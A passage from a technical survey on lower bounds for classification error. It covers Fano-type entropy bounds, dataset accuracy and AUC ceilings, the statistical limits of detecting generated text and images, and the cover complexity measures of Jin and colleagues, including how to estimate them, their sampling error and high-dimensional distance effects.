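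For equally likely classes, Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simpler version:

R ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits the input provides about the label. If the input provides 2 bits, the simple bound is 0.10 for ten classes and 0.55 for a hundred. The full inequality gives 0.19 for ten classes. With two classes the simple bound is −I, which is never above zero, so it is useless.

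The full Fano inequality does give a useful lower bound on the Bayes error for two classes. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) combines it with an upper bound of H(Y|X)/2. For the Gaussians at Δ = 2, the conditional entropy is about 0.514 bits, which places the Bayes error between 0.115 and 0.257, a narrower range than the Bhattacharyya bounds give.

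*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) surveys many refinements, including a bound based on distances between pairs of classes. All these bounds need a reliable value for the entropy or distance they use. A trained network's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class) is not a safe substitute for the conditional entropy. The loss is at least as high as the entropy and may be much higher, so the resulting "lower bound" could exceed the Bayes error. Studies that use Fano's inequality to set a ceiling on emotion recognition accuracy instead estimate the entropy from annotators' votes.

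### A ceiling computed from a dataset

The bounds so far need the class distributions. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification*, instead compute a ceiling from the examples in a dataset. A classifier must give the same answer to examples with identical inputs. If P(x) positive and N(x) negative examples share the input x, at most max(P(x), N(x)) of them can be classified correctly. Adding these up and dividing by the number of examples m gives the highest possible accuracy:

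accuracy ≤ (1/m) Σ max(P(x), N(x))

They derive a similar ceiling for the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, it is

AUC ≤ 1/(2n₊n₋) × Σ max(P(x)N(x′), P(x′)N(x))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of distinct inputs x and x′, including each input paired with itself. Ranking the inputs by their share of positive examples attains it. Suppose 50 examples share one input and 50 share another, with 40 positives at the first and 10 at the second. Both ceilings are then 0.8.

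Jing and colleagues measure overlap by comparing how the positive and negative examples are distributed over the inputs. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each distribution from the mean of the two. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it doesn't change when the two distributions are swapped. It ranges from 0 to 1 in bits, and the overlap is 1 minus this value. When the dataset has as many positives as negatives, the overlap equals the conditional entropy of the label, so the two-class entropy bounds apply to it.

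Datasets with the same class overlap can have different AUC ceilings. In a numerical search for the highest and lowest ceilings possible at each overlap, both fell steadily from 1 with no overlap to 0.5 with complete overlap. The ceilings of the four real datasets tested lay between these bounds.

On these four datasets they also compared the ceilings with eight standard types of classifier, trained and tested on the same examples. On the dataset AID, the accuracy ceiling was 0.8015. A decision tree and a random forest (a vote among many trees) reached it exactly, while logistic regression reached 0.5546. The AUC ceiling there was 0.9112, and the best classifier reached 0.7961. In one case, on the dataset SUD, a classifier's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.9396, above the ceiling of 0.9381. That area has more than one definition, which may explain the discrepancy.

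Matching the accuracy ceiling is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on new data, because a flexible classifier can reach the ceiling by memorising the majority label of each input. The ceiling is also uninformative when inputs rarely repeat. In the earlier example of a million possible inputs with coin-toss labels, it would usually be 1 for a sample of 1,000. It is most useful for tables with few possible rows and many examples of each. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes discrete inputs and ignores the distance between examples.

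Their feature experiments are easier to apply. The AUC ceiling rose as they added features, until a subset of the features reached the maximum. As expected, transforming those features did not raise the ceiling further.

### Limits on detecting generated text and images

A detector of machine-generated text is a two-class classifier, so the same identity limits it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, treats human and machine writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. If both sources are equally likely, no detector can have an error below ½(1 − TV). Zero error is possible only if the two sources could never produce the same text. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) applies the formula to generated images and videos, but cautions that the formula neither estimates the distributions nor guarantees that a trained detector finds the best rule.

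Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove that in the extreme case where a generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly, no detector can beat always guessing the more common source. They also trained an image generator on each of 19 datasets and tested six detectors on equal numbers of real and generated images of 32 × 32 pixels. They measured a dataset's complexity by how poorly it compresses. Average accuracy across the six detectors was 76.3% on FashionMNIST (simple pictures of clothing), 98.8% on a moderately complex set of skin images, and 84.8% on Food101 (highly varied food photographs). Their explanation is that generators copy simple data almost perfectly, while the variety of complex data hides the generators' mistakes.

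Their best detector, a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, was right on 93.8% to 100% of the images, depending on the dataset. With equal priors, an accuracy of 93.8% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.876 between the real and generated distributions. On CIFAR-10, the smallest detector was right 57.7% of the time and the fine-tuned network 99.9%, so nearly all of the small detector's errors were excess error. The prediction that detectors will eventually fail therefore depends on future generators coming much closer to the real distribution.

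Excess error can also easily be mistaken for overlap in text classification. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), the best detector had an average AUC of 0.976 on unaltered text. A detector that flags a share t of human texts can flag at most t + TV of the machine texts, so this AUC implies a TV of at least 0.78 and a Bayes error of at most 0.11. When 5% to 50% of the text was replaced at random, the same detector's average AUC fell to 0.788. Clipping its score kept the AUC at 0.951, so most of the fall was not due to overlap.

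More text can also reduce the error. If the distance for a single text is δ, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is at most √(1 − δ²). For n independent texts from the same source, the coefficients multiply, so the Bayes error is at most ½(1 − δ²)^(n/2). With δ = 0.1, the error is 0.45 for one text and at most 0.041 for 500. Schnell lists other ways to change the problem, such as questioning the writer, adding a watermark to machine text, or keeping a signed record of how a document was produced.

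Universities usually have only one essay from a student and do not know how that student writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the limit of t + TV to this case. Suppose one student's writing is within a distance of 0.05 of machine text, and the university allows a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student. The detector can then catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. If 10% of students are that close and the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays, it must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays on average. These distances are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real students.

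These distances are difficult to measure because a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on them. With equal priors, an accuracy of a shows that the distance is at least 2a − 1. Proving that detection is hard requires an upper limit, and a classifier that fails may simply be a poor one, as Garland points out. For example, Schnell reports that Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on 91 essays by non-native English writers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. Another group later built detectors for essays from one standardised exam, and found almost perfect separation from ChatGPT's essays and no disadvantage for non-native writers. The two studies used different essays, but the second makes it unsafe to treat the 61.3% as a measure of overlap.

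## Total cover, self cover and mutual cover

Covering measures describe class overlap using the distances between inputs, which the accuracy ceiling of Jing and colleagues does not take into account. *Quantifying the generalization error in deep learning in terms of data distribution* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced them as part of a theory of how well neural networks classify new data. The theory uses a single number, cover complexity, to express how hard a dataset is to learn. Cover complexity tends to rise when classes mix, as the Bayes error does. Unlike the Bayes error, it also depends on the training set and on how distance is measured.

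### From balls to cover complexity

Jin and colleagues scale the data so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. An input with d coordinates is then a point in a d-dimensional cube, and the distance between any two inputs is at most √d, the length of the cube's diagonal.

Draw a ball of radius r around every training point. Then h(r) is the probability that a new random input lands in at least one of the balls, which means that it lies within r of some training point. The balls cover nothing at r = 0 and the whole cube once r exceeds √d, so h climbs from 0 to 1. Total cover is the average height of this curve:

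total cover = (1/√d) ∫ h(r) dr, with r running from 0 to √d

Total cover increases when the training set gains points, and it is higher when the data are concentrated around the points already there. It does not depend on the labels, so shuffling the training labels would not change it.

To bring in the labels, Jin and colleagues split the training set by class. The self cover of class i is the same average, computed with training points and random inputs that both come from class i. It is high when the class is compact and its training points are spread well through it. The mutual cover of classes i and j uses the training points of class i and random inputs from class j, so it is high when the inputs of j lie close to training points of i.

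Mutual cover depends on the order of the two classes. Suppose class 1 is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, while all inputs of class 2 are very close to 0.5. A large training set from class 1 contains points near 0.5 and covers class 2 almost completely, so the mutual cover of class 2 by class 1 is close to 1. In the other direction, the inputs of class 1 are on average 0.25 away from the training points of class 2, so the mutual cover is 0.75.

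With K classes there are K self covers and K(K − 1) mutual covers. The last two measures combine their means:

cover difference = mean self cover − mean mutual cover

cover complexity = (1 − total cover) / cover difference

The numerator is large when a widely spread distribution has few training points. The denominator is small when the training points of a class lie almost as close to the inputs of other classes as to those of their own. If the classes aren't equally common, Jin and colleagues suggest weighting the means by the classes' probabilities.

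### Cover as an average distance

These definitions have a plainer reading. Take a random input whose nearest training point is 0.3 away. Balls with a radius below 0.3 miss this input and larger balls contain it, so the range of radii that miss it has length 0.3, the same as the distance. Averaging over inputs gives

mean distance to the nearest training point = ∫ (1 − h(r)) dr

Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026), in *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, use this identity to study how well a set of n points can represent a distribution. Since no distance in the cube exceeds √d, it turns total cover into

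total cover = 1 − (mean distance to the nearest training point) / √d

Self cover and mutual cover take the same form, with the distances measured to the nearest training point of one class. Write N for the mean distance from a random input to the nearest training point of any class, W for the mean distance to the nearest training point of the input's own class, and B for the mean distance to the nearest training point of another class, averaged over all ordered pairs of classes. The factors of √d cancel, leaving

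cover complexity = N / (B − W)

A cover complexity of 10 therefore means that the typical distance to the nearest training point is ten times the extra distance to a training point of some other class. The table uses this interpretation for four of the image datasets that Jin and colleagues measured. COIL-20 contains photographs of 20 objects from many angles. The two distance columns are calculated from the covers and the number of pixel values in each dataset.

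| Dataset | Total cover | Cover difference | N | B − W | Cover complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | 0.918 | 0.2385 | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.35 |
| MNIST | 0.848 | 0.1053 | 4.26 | 2.95 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.833 | 0.0163 | 9.25 | 0.90 | 10.2 |
| SVHN | 0.903 | 0.0076 | 5.35 | 0.42 | 12.7 |

SVHN has a higher total cover than MNIST, but its cover complexity is almost nine times as high. An SVHN photograph of a house number has a fairly close neighbour in the training set, but it is only slightly closer to training images of its own digit than to those of other digits. This is presumably because the distance between two photographs depends mostly on colour and background.

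Jin and colleagues also prove that h(r) is at least 1 − (√d/r)(1 − total cover). This is Markov's inequality applied to distances, and it limits how many inputs can be far from the training set when the average distance is small. At most half of inputs can be 2N or more away, so at least half of MNIST digits lie within 8.5 of a training digit.

### What changes the measures

Dividing all coordinates by the same number divides N, W and B by that number, so their ratio stays the same. Jin and colleagues prove this from the integrals and note that shifting all the data has no effect either. It follows from the distance formula that rotating the data or adding a coordinate with the same value everywhere also preserves cover complexity. Adding a constant coordinate does change the covers, because it increases √d.

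Stretching a single coordinate, however, can change the cover complexity. Suppose the inputs of class 1 lie on a vertical line and those of class 2 on a parallel line one unit away. Each class's inputs are spread evenly over a length s, with one training point in the middle. The cover complexity is 0.32 when s = 1 and 8.9 when s = 10, because the distances along the lines are then much larger than the distance between them. Recording the vertical coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres would cause this change. The Bayes error is zero in both cases.

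N also falls as the training set grows. Jin and colleagues prove that total cover approaches 1 as random training points are added. With enough points, every ball that holds at least a share ε of the data very probably contains a training point. If such a ball has radius r/2, every input in it is within r of that training point. As ε shrinks, these balls contain practically all the data. The number of points required grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem gives no general rate for total cover, because the share of the data inside these balls depends on the distribution.

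### The two-interval example

In the earlier example of two equally common classes, class 1 is uniform from 0 to 0.6 and class 2 is uniform from 0.4 to 1. Suppose the training set has one point per class, 0.3 for class 1 and 0.7 for class 2. The table gives the covered probability at several radii. The two classes are mirror images, so self cover is the same for both classes, and so is mutual cover.

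| Radius r | Own class | Other class | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average heights of these curves follow most easily from the distances. An input of class 1 is on average 0.15 away from 0.3, the centre of its interval, so self cover is 0.85. All inputs of class 2 lie to the right of 0.3 and their mean is 0.7, so their average distance from 0.3 is 0.4 and mutual cover is 0.60. For a random input from either class, the nearer of the two training points is on average 0.133 away, which gives a total cover of 0.867. Hence

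cover difference = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25

cover complexity = 0.133 / 0.25 = 0.53

A less fortunate training set can make the cover complexity negative. If the class 1 point is 0.55 and the class 2 point is 0.45, both labels are still possible at these points, but each point lies closer to the bulk of the other class. W is then 0.254 and B is 0.1875, so the cover difference is −0.067 and the cover complexity is −2.6. A negative value means that the training labels are misleading on average. The nearest-neighbour rule trained on these two points would be wrong on 83% of new inputs.

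Changing the priors can change the Bayes error without changing cover complexity. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and the original training points 0.3 and 0.7, the Bayes error falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Cover complexity is still 0.53, because the mirror symmetry keeps N, W and B the same.

These figures draw the random inputs of each class from its class density, as in labelled test data. Jin and colleagues allow an input to have several correct labels, so their formal definition takes the random inputs of class 1 from all inputs for which 1 is a correct label, whichever class produced them. In the two-interval example, this gives the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6 extra weight in both classes and raises cover complexity to 0.71. The two versions agree when every input has only one correct label. They differ most for two Gaussian classes. If every possible label counts as correct, both classes contain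 all inputs, and the cover difference is zero no matter how far apart the means are.

### Identical classes

When all classes have the same distribution, the training points of class i are on average exactly as far from the inputs of any other class as from those of their own. Every mutual cover that uses these training points then equals their self cover, so the cover difference is zero for any training set. Cover complexity is then undefined because its denominator is zero.

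Jin and colleagues came close to this case by giving every MNIST image a random label. In 50 repetitions, the smallest absolute value of cover complexity was about 300, compared with 1.44 for the true labels. Random labels don't change total cover, which is 0.848, so the cover difference was at most about 0.0005 in size, roughly 1/200 of its size with the true labels. A small difference remained because the images that happen to receive one label differ slightly from those that receive another.

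Averaging over pairs of classes can hide two identical classes among many others. Suppose there are ten equally common, compact classes, all equally far apart except for two that coincide. No classifier can tell those two apart, so the Bayes error is 0.1. But the overlap affects only two of the 90 ordered pairs, so the cover difference is just 2% lower than if all ten classes were separate.

### Interleaved classes

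*Reducing Data Complexity using Autoencoders with Class-informed Loss Functions* (2021) cites a list by Ho and Basu of what makes a classification problem difficult: ambiguous classes, complicated boundaries, and samples that are sparse for the number of dimensions. Only ambiguity raises the Bayes error, but all three can raise cover complexity.

The earlier example of a thousand equal stripes with alternating classes shows the effect of the boundary alone, because its Bayes error is zero. With 50 random training points, N is about 0.01. Shifting an input by one stripe, a distance of 0.001, moves it into the other class, so B and W differ by at most 0.001. Cover complexity is therefore at least about 10 in absolute value, similar to CIFAR-10's.

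With a million training points, nearly every input has a training point of its own class very close to it. The nearest training point of the other class is on average 0.00025 away, just across the edge of the stripe. N is 0.0000005, and cover complexity falls to 0.002. The nearest-neighbour rule improves in the same way. For the stripes, cover complexity describes how hard the problem is at a given sample size, while the Bayes error is zero at every sample size.

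Cover complexity can also fall to zero while ambiguity remains. In the two-interval example, two-thirds of class 2 lies above 0.6, where class 1 never occurs. These inputs are on average 0.2 away from class 1 however many training points there are, so B cannot fall below 0.133. N shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training points. Cover complexity is therefore about 0.04 with 100 random training points and about 0.0004 with 10,000, while the Bayes error stays at 0.167.

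### Limits for large samples

Cover complexity may not approach zero as the sample grows if every input is possible under both classes. In one example, two equally common classes have densities p₁ and p₂ on the interval from 0 to 1. Each density is constant on a few pieces and never zero. The training set has n random points, half from each class.

The calculation starts with the distance from one fixed input x to the nearest of m random points with density p. All m points miss the range within t of x with probability (1 − P)^m, where P is the probability that a single point lands in that range. For small t, P is about 2t p(x), and the probability of missing is about exp(−2m p(x) t). Integrating this over t gives the mean distance:

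1 / (2m p(x))

*Poisson limits for empirical point processes* (Dabrowski, Ivanoff and Kulik, 2018) proves the corresponding limit, in which the gaps from x to the next sample point on the left and on the right are independent exponential variables, each with mean 1/(m p(x)). The smaller gap then has mean 1/(2m p(x)). The result holds for any fixed x inside the interval, so it also applies to inputs from the other class.

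Averaging over inputs gives the three distances. For N, all n points count and their density is the same as that of the inputs, so the two densities cancel and N = 1/(2n). For W there are n/2 points, the densities cancel again, and W = 1/n. For B they do not cancel. If A is the mean of ∫ p₂/p₁ dx and ∫ p₁/p₂ dx, then B = A/n. Dividing N by B − W gives the limit

cover complexity → 1 / (2(A − 1))

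The formula does not depend on the sample size. A is at least 1 because a positive number plus its reciprocal is never below 2. It equals 1 only when the densities are identical. With K equally common classes, the 2 in the formula becomes K, and A is the mean over all ordered pairs.

Similar integrals appear in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026), which estimates an average for one population from labelled examples of another by giving each unlabelled point the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Viel shows that the usual convergence rates hold on unbounded ranges if certain integrals are finite, including the integral of the squared target density divided by the source density. Mutual cover poses the same geometric problem, with the training points of one class as the source and the inputs of another as the target.

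### Equal Bayes errors, different cover complexities

For some families of distributions, cover complexity and the Bayes error rise and fall together. For example, class 1 can have one density on the left half of an interval and a lower one on the right half, with class 2 as its mirror image.

| Densities of class 1 on the two halves | Bayes error | Limit of cover complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 24.8 |
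| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The relation breaks down when the densities change shape. Suppose both classes have density 1 on the left half of the interval. Class 1 has density 1.8 on the third quarter and 0.2 on the fourth, and class 2 has the reverse. The posteriors are 0.5 on the left half and 0.9 and 0.1 on the right, so the Bayes error is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3. The pair with densities 1.4 and 0.6 has the same Bayes error. But A is 2.78 for the first pair and 1.38 for the second, so their limiting cover complexities are 0.28 and 1.31.

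Two classes with mirrored densities, each 1.686 on one half and 0.314 on the other, also have a limit of 0.28, but their Bayes error is only 0.157. Cover complexity therefore does not determine the Bayes error, even with unlimited data.

In all these examples the combined density of the two classes is the same everywhere, which makes the reason easy to see. If m is the smaller posterior at an input, the Bayes error is the average of m over the interval, and A is the average of

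½ (m/(1 − m) + (1 − m)/m)

This expression is 1 at m = 0.5, 1.38 at m = 0.3 and 4.56 at m = 0.1, and it grows without limit as m approaches zero. Inputs where one class is rare therefore dominate A, although they contribute least to the Bayes error. The lower cover complexity still reflects the error of one classifier, the nearest-neighbour rule, which with unlimited data is wrong on 34% of inputs for the pair with quarters and 42% for the pair with halves.

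### Uninformative coordinates

Adding coordinates that are uniform from 0 to 1 for both classes to the earlier pair, with densities 1.4 and 0.6, gives no information about the class. The posteriors therefore do not change and the Bayes error stays at 0.3, but the distances between points do change. In d dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest of m random points is proportional to (m p(x)) to the power −1/d. *Laws of large numbers and nearest neighbor distances* (Penrose and Yukich, 2009) gives the exact constant for distances within a single sample, if the density is bounded away from zero and infinity on a bounded region of a suitable shape. The constant cancels in the ratio, and the limiting cover complexity is 1.31 in one dimension, 3.97 in two and 27.3 in ten.

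For large d, the limit for two equally common classes on the unit cube is close to d divided by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in both directions, using natural logarithms. In this example the average divergence is 0.339, so the approximation gives 29.5 for ten dimensions. Adding enough uninformative coordinates to double d therefore roughly doubles cover complexity but leaves the Bayes error unchanged.

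But real samples in high dimensions are far from this limit. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky warn that a related limit, for optimally placed points, is informative only when n^(1/d) is large. The same condition applies here because distances shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004. If the formula held at that size, going from one training image to 50,000 would shorten the nearest distance by less than 1%. The covers of an image dataset therefore have to be computed from the images themselves.

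## Estimating cover by counting test points near training points

Nobody can compute cover exactly for photographs because their distribution is unknown, so Jin and colleagues estimate it from a test set. They estimate h(r), the probability that a new input lands within radius r of a training point, as the share of test points that do.

### The procedure

The counting method has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of radii between 0 and √d, where d is the number of coordinates.
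2. At each radius, find the share of test points within that distance of at least one training point.
3. Average these shares over the grid to get total cover.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every pair of classes, with the training points of class i and the test points of class j. Pairs with i = j give the self covers, and the others give the mutual covers.

Total cover also equals 1 − m/√d, where m is the mean distance to the nearest training point. Averaging that distance over the test points therefore estimates total cover without a grid or rounding. A grid of 100 radii can be wrong by up to 0.01, which is more than the cover difference of the house-number dataset SVHN (0.0076).

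One pass through the data is enough to estimate all the covers if it records each test point's distance to the nearest training point of each class. The table lists these distances for the earlier example of two overlapping intervals, with training points at 0.3 (class 1) and 0.7 (class 2) and four test points.

| Test point | Class | Distance to class 1 | Distance to class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
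| 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The smaller distance in each row averages 0.1625, so total cover is 0.8375. Distances to the point's own class average 0.1875 and distances to the other class average 0.4125, so the cover difference is 0.225. The estimated cover complexity is 0.1625/0.225 = 0.72. The exact value is 0.53, and four test points are too few for a close estimate.

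Comparing m test points with n training points in d dimensions takes about n × m × d operations. For CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues used 49,000 training and 10,000 test images. This requires about 1.5 trillion squared differences, which a graphics processor can compute quickly. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) note in *VC-dimension and generalization in geometric machine learning with applications to active learning* that faster search methods exist, but in high dimensions these return only approximate neighbours. An approximate neighbour is never closer than the true one, so these methods can underestimate cover.

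### Sampling error

For a fixed training set, each of the m test points lands inside the balls with probability h, independently of the others. The share covered at one radius therefore has a standard error of √(h(1 − h)/m), or about 0.0036 for h = 0.85 and m = 10,000. The standard error of total cover is at most the value this formula gives with total cover in place of h, and is usually much smaller. For example, it would be about 0.0005 if the nearest distances in MNIST had a standard deviation of 1.5.

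Estimates for single pairs of classes are much noisier. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the standard error at one radius is 0.036 when h = 0.85, which is larger than the dataset's cover difference of 0.027. COIL-20, the photographs of 20 objects, has only 12 test images per class. Averaging over the 9,900 ordered pairs in CIFAR-100 reduces the noise, but by less than if the estimates were independent, because every test image contributes to 99 mutual covers.

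The cover difference is calculated by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in it can change the cover complexity a lot. For SVHN, changing the cover difference by 0.001 in either direction moves cover complexity from 12.7 to 11.2 or 14.6. For MNIST, which has a cover difference of 0.105, the same change leaves cover complexity between 1.43 and 1.46.

Much of the error cancels in the difference between self cover and mutual cover, because an image that is unusually far from its own class tends to be far from the other classes too. Suppose both distances have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.95. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of their mean difference is then 0.006, compared with 0.028 if they were independent. Error bars should therefore be calculated from the difference for each test image, to account for this correlation.

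These standard errors don't include the variation from one training set to another. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives an extreme example. Most of the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in very many dimensions, and a small share lies at its centre. Random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, but all are at distance 1 from the centre. With a covering radius of 1.2, a training set covers everything if it includes a central point and almost nothing if it doesn't. Total cover changes less because it averages over all radii, and the mean nearest distance falls only from about 1.41 to 1.

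### Separate training and test points

If the training points also served as test points, total cover and self cover would both be 1, because every point is at distance zero from itself. Cover complexity would then be 0, even with random labels. Only mutual cover would be unaffected, since its two sets of points come from different classes.

When there are too few examples for a separate test set, each point can be tested against all the others. Maurer analyses this leave-one-out estimate as an extension of the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance of meeting a new species from the number of species seen exactly once. Leaving out a point removes only the part of the covered region that no other ball covers. These parts do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and the average loss is at most 1/n. Maurer proves that the estimate's root-mean-square error is at most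 √(7/n), which is about 0.026 for 10,000 points. A separate test set of that size has a standard error of at most 0.005. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves guarantees of order 1/n for leave-one-out estimates of other sets that depend on the sample.

Leave-one-out estimates are not reliable on features from a network trained on the same points, because the omitted point has already influenced the features.

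Near-duplicates can undermine even a proper train-test split. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for them using the features of a trained network and checked the candidates by eye. They found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 had a duplicate in the training set, as did 891 in CIFAR-100. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports about 800 for CIFAR-10, counting any two images that show the same object in the same pose as duplicates.

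Duplicates make a dataset look easier. If the 286 images in CIFAR-10 were exact copies and otherwise typical, removing them would raise the mean distance to the nearest training image from 9.25 to 9.52, and the mean distance to the image's own class by at least as much. Distances to other classes would hardly change, so the gap between own-class and other-class distances would shrink from 0.90 to about 0.63, and cover complexity would rise from 10.2 to about 15.

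The real effect is probably smaller, because Barz and Denzler found no exact copies in CIFAR-10, and *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports that very similar images can be far apart in pixel distance. Duplicates also lower a classifier's measured error. One standard network had an error of 0% on the duplicated CIFAR-10 images and 5.3% on the full test set.

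COIL-20 has a similar problem. Its makers photographed each object every 5 degrees, and Jin and colleagues used every sixth photograph for testing. Each test image therefore has training images of the same object only 5 degrees away on both sides, which helps explain COIL-20's very low cover complexity of 0.35.

### How many training points are enough

Jin and colleagues' proof that total cover approaches 1 as the training set grows relies on an ε-net, a set with at least one point in every ball that holds at least a share ε of the data. How many random points are needed to form one depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of balls, which is the largest number of points from which balls can pick out every possible subset. On a line, balls are intervals, and an interval can contain neither of two points, either one, or both. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without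 the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Richard Dudley proved in 1979 that Euclidean balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

A standard theorem then guarantees that a random sample is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − η if its size is at least a constant times

(d + 1)/ε × ln((d + 1)/ε) + (1/ε) × ln(1/η)

Total cover is then at least the average, over r, of the share of the data inside balls of radius up to r/2 that each hold at least ε of the data. This lower bound tends to 1 as ε shrinks.

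For images the theorem guarantees very little. With the constant set to 1 and the second term ignored, the 55,000 MNIST training images form an ε-net only for ε of about 0.12 or more, so the guarantee covers only balls that hold at least about an eighth of all digits. For CIFAR-10 the formula gives 0.54, which is above the theorem's upper limit of 0.5 for ε. The theorem explains why total cover rises with more data, but it does not imply the observed value of 0.83 for CIFAR-10.

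Another bound depends on how widely the data are spread. Suppose the data are divided into N cells, each small enough to fit in a ball of radius r/2. If a cell has probability p, all n training points miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected uncovered share. This product is at most 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718, so the expected uncovered share at radius r is at most N/(en).

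*The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) gives this bound with N counted for balls of radius r, but that version can fail. Suppose a thousand equally likely points are all at distance 1 from a hub and 2 from each other. One ball of radius 1 around the hub contains them all, so N = 1 for r = 1, but ten training points cover at most ten of the thousand.

With 50,000 training points, the bound keeps the expected uncovered share below 0.1 if N, the number of cells needed, is at most about 13,600. N depends on the intrinsic dimension s of the data, which can be much lower than the number of pixels. *Data-intrinsic approximation in metric spaces* (Dölz and Multerer, 2025) gives conditions under which N grows like r to the power −s as the radius r shrinks. If s is 10, halving the radius multiplies N by about 1,000.

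### Balls chosen from the same data

Estimating cover with a separate test set does not require VC theory, because the training points are fixed before the test points are counted. In active learning, however, an algorithm picks a few examples from a large unlabelled pool for people to label. One such method, ProbCover, picks the points whose balls contain as much of the pool as possible. Counting the pool points in those balls tends to overestimate cover, because the method chose the balls using the same pool.

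Do and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every choice of balls at once. For k balls of equal radius and a pool of n points, the probability that some choice has a counted share wrong by t or more is at most

(C/t) × √(2V k ln(3k)/n)

where V is the VC dimension of balls and C is a constant. For ten balls in 3,072 dimensions and t = 0.1, this bound falls below 1 only beyond about 21 million points, even if C is 1. If every point in the pool is a centre, then k = n and the bound is useless at any sample size, as it should be, since the points would then all cover themselves.

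The other bounds make assumptions about the data, for example that few data points lie close to a ball's boundary. When the data lie on a smooth surface and the balls are centred on it, the surface's dimension replaces the number of pixels in the bound. One bound, for centres chosen from the pool, does not contain the dimension. With ten centres and 5 million points, it limits the probability of an error of 0.1 or more to about 0.08, provided the surface is smooth enough for the theorem to apply at that scale.

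The VC dimension of balls also depends on the distance function. With 3,072 coordinates, it is 3,073 for Euclidean distance, 4,608 for the largest difference in any coordinate, and at least 5,120 for the sum of the absolute differences. In three or more dimensions, some distance functions that differ from Euclidean distance by an arbitrarily small percentage give balls an infinite VC dimension.

Estimates can be more accurate even when the VC dimension is higher. Do and colleagues drew points uniformly from a five-dimensional cube and estimated how much of it a single ball could cover. Their estimates were more accurate with the sum of absolute differences than with Euclidean distance, although the sum of absolute differences has the higher VC dimension.

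### Distances in many dimensions

In a space with many independent coordinates, almost all distances between points are nearly the same. Among 50,000 random points in a unit square, the nearest neighbour of a new point is about 0.002 away, and a typical point is about 0.5 away. Among 50,000 random images, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, the nearest neighbour of a new image is about 21.7 away, and a typical image is about 22.6 away.

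This distance concentration can hide a clear difference between classes. If the random images are given one more coordinate, equal to 0 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, the Bayes error is zero because this coordinate determines the class. But it adds only about 0.023 to the distance between images of different classes, so cover complexity is roughly 900, about three times the smallest absolute value for MNIST with random labels.

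One proposed remedy was to replace the squares in the distance formula with powers below 1. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) prove in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* that, for broad classes of distributions with independent coordinates, concentration still strengthens exponentially with the number of dimensions for any power. They also identify distributions for which a small power helps. Simulations in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) show the same loss of contrast for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data.

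Real images are far from random, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The mean nearest distance in CIFAR-10 is 9.25, less than half that of the random images. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports that the intrinsic dimension of network features is also often much lower than their number of coordinates, but in its experiments even 32 dimensions were enough to harm approximate neighbour search.

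### The choice of distance and representation

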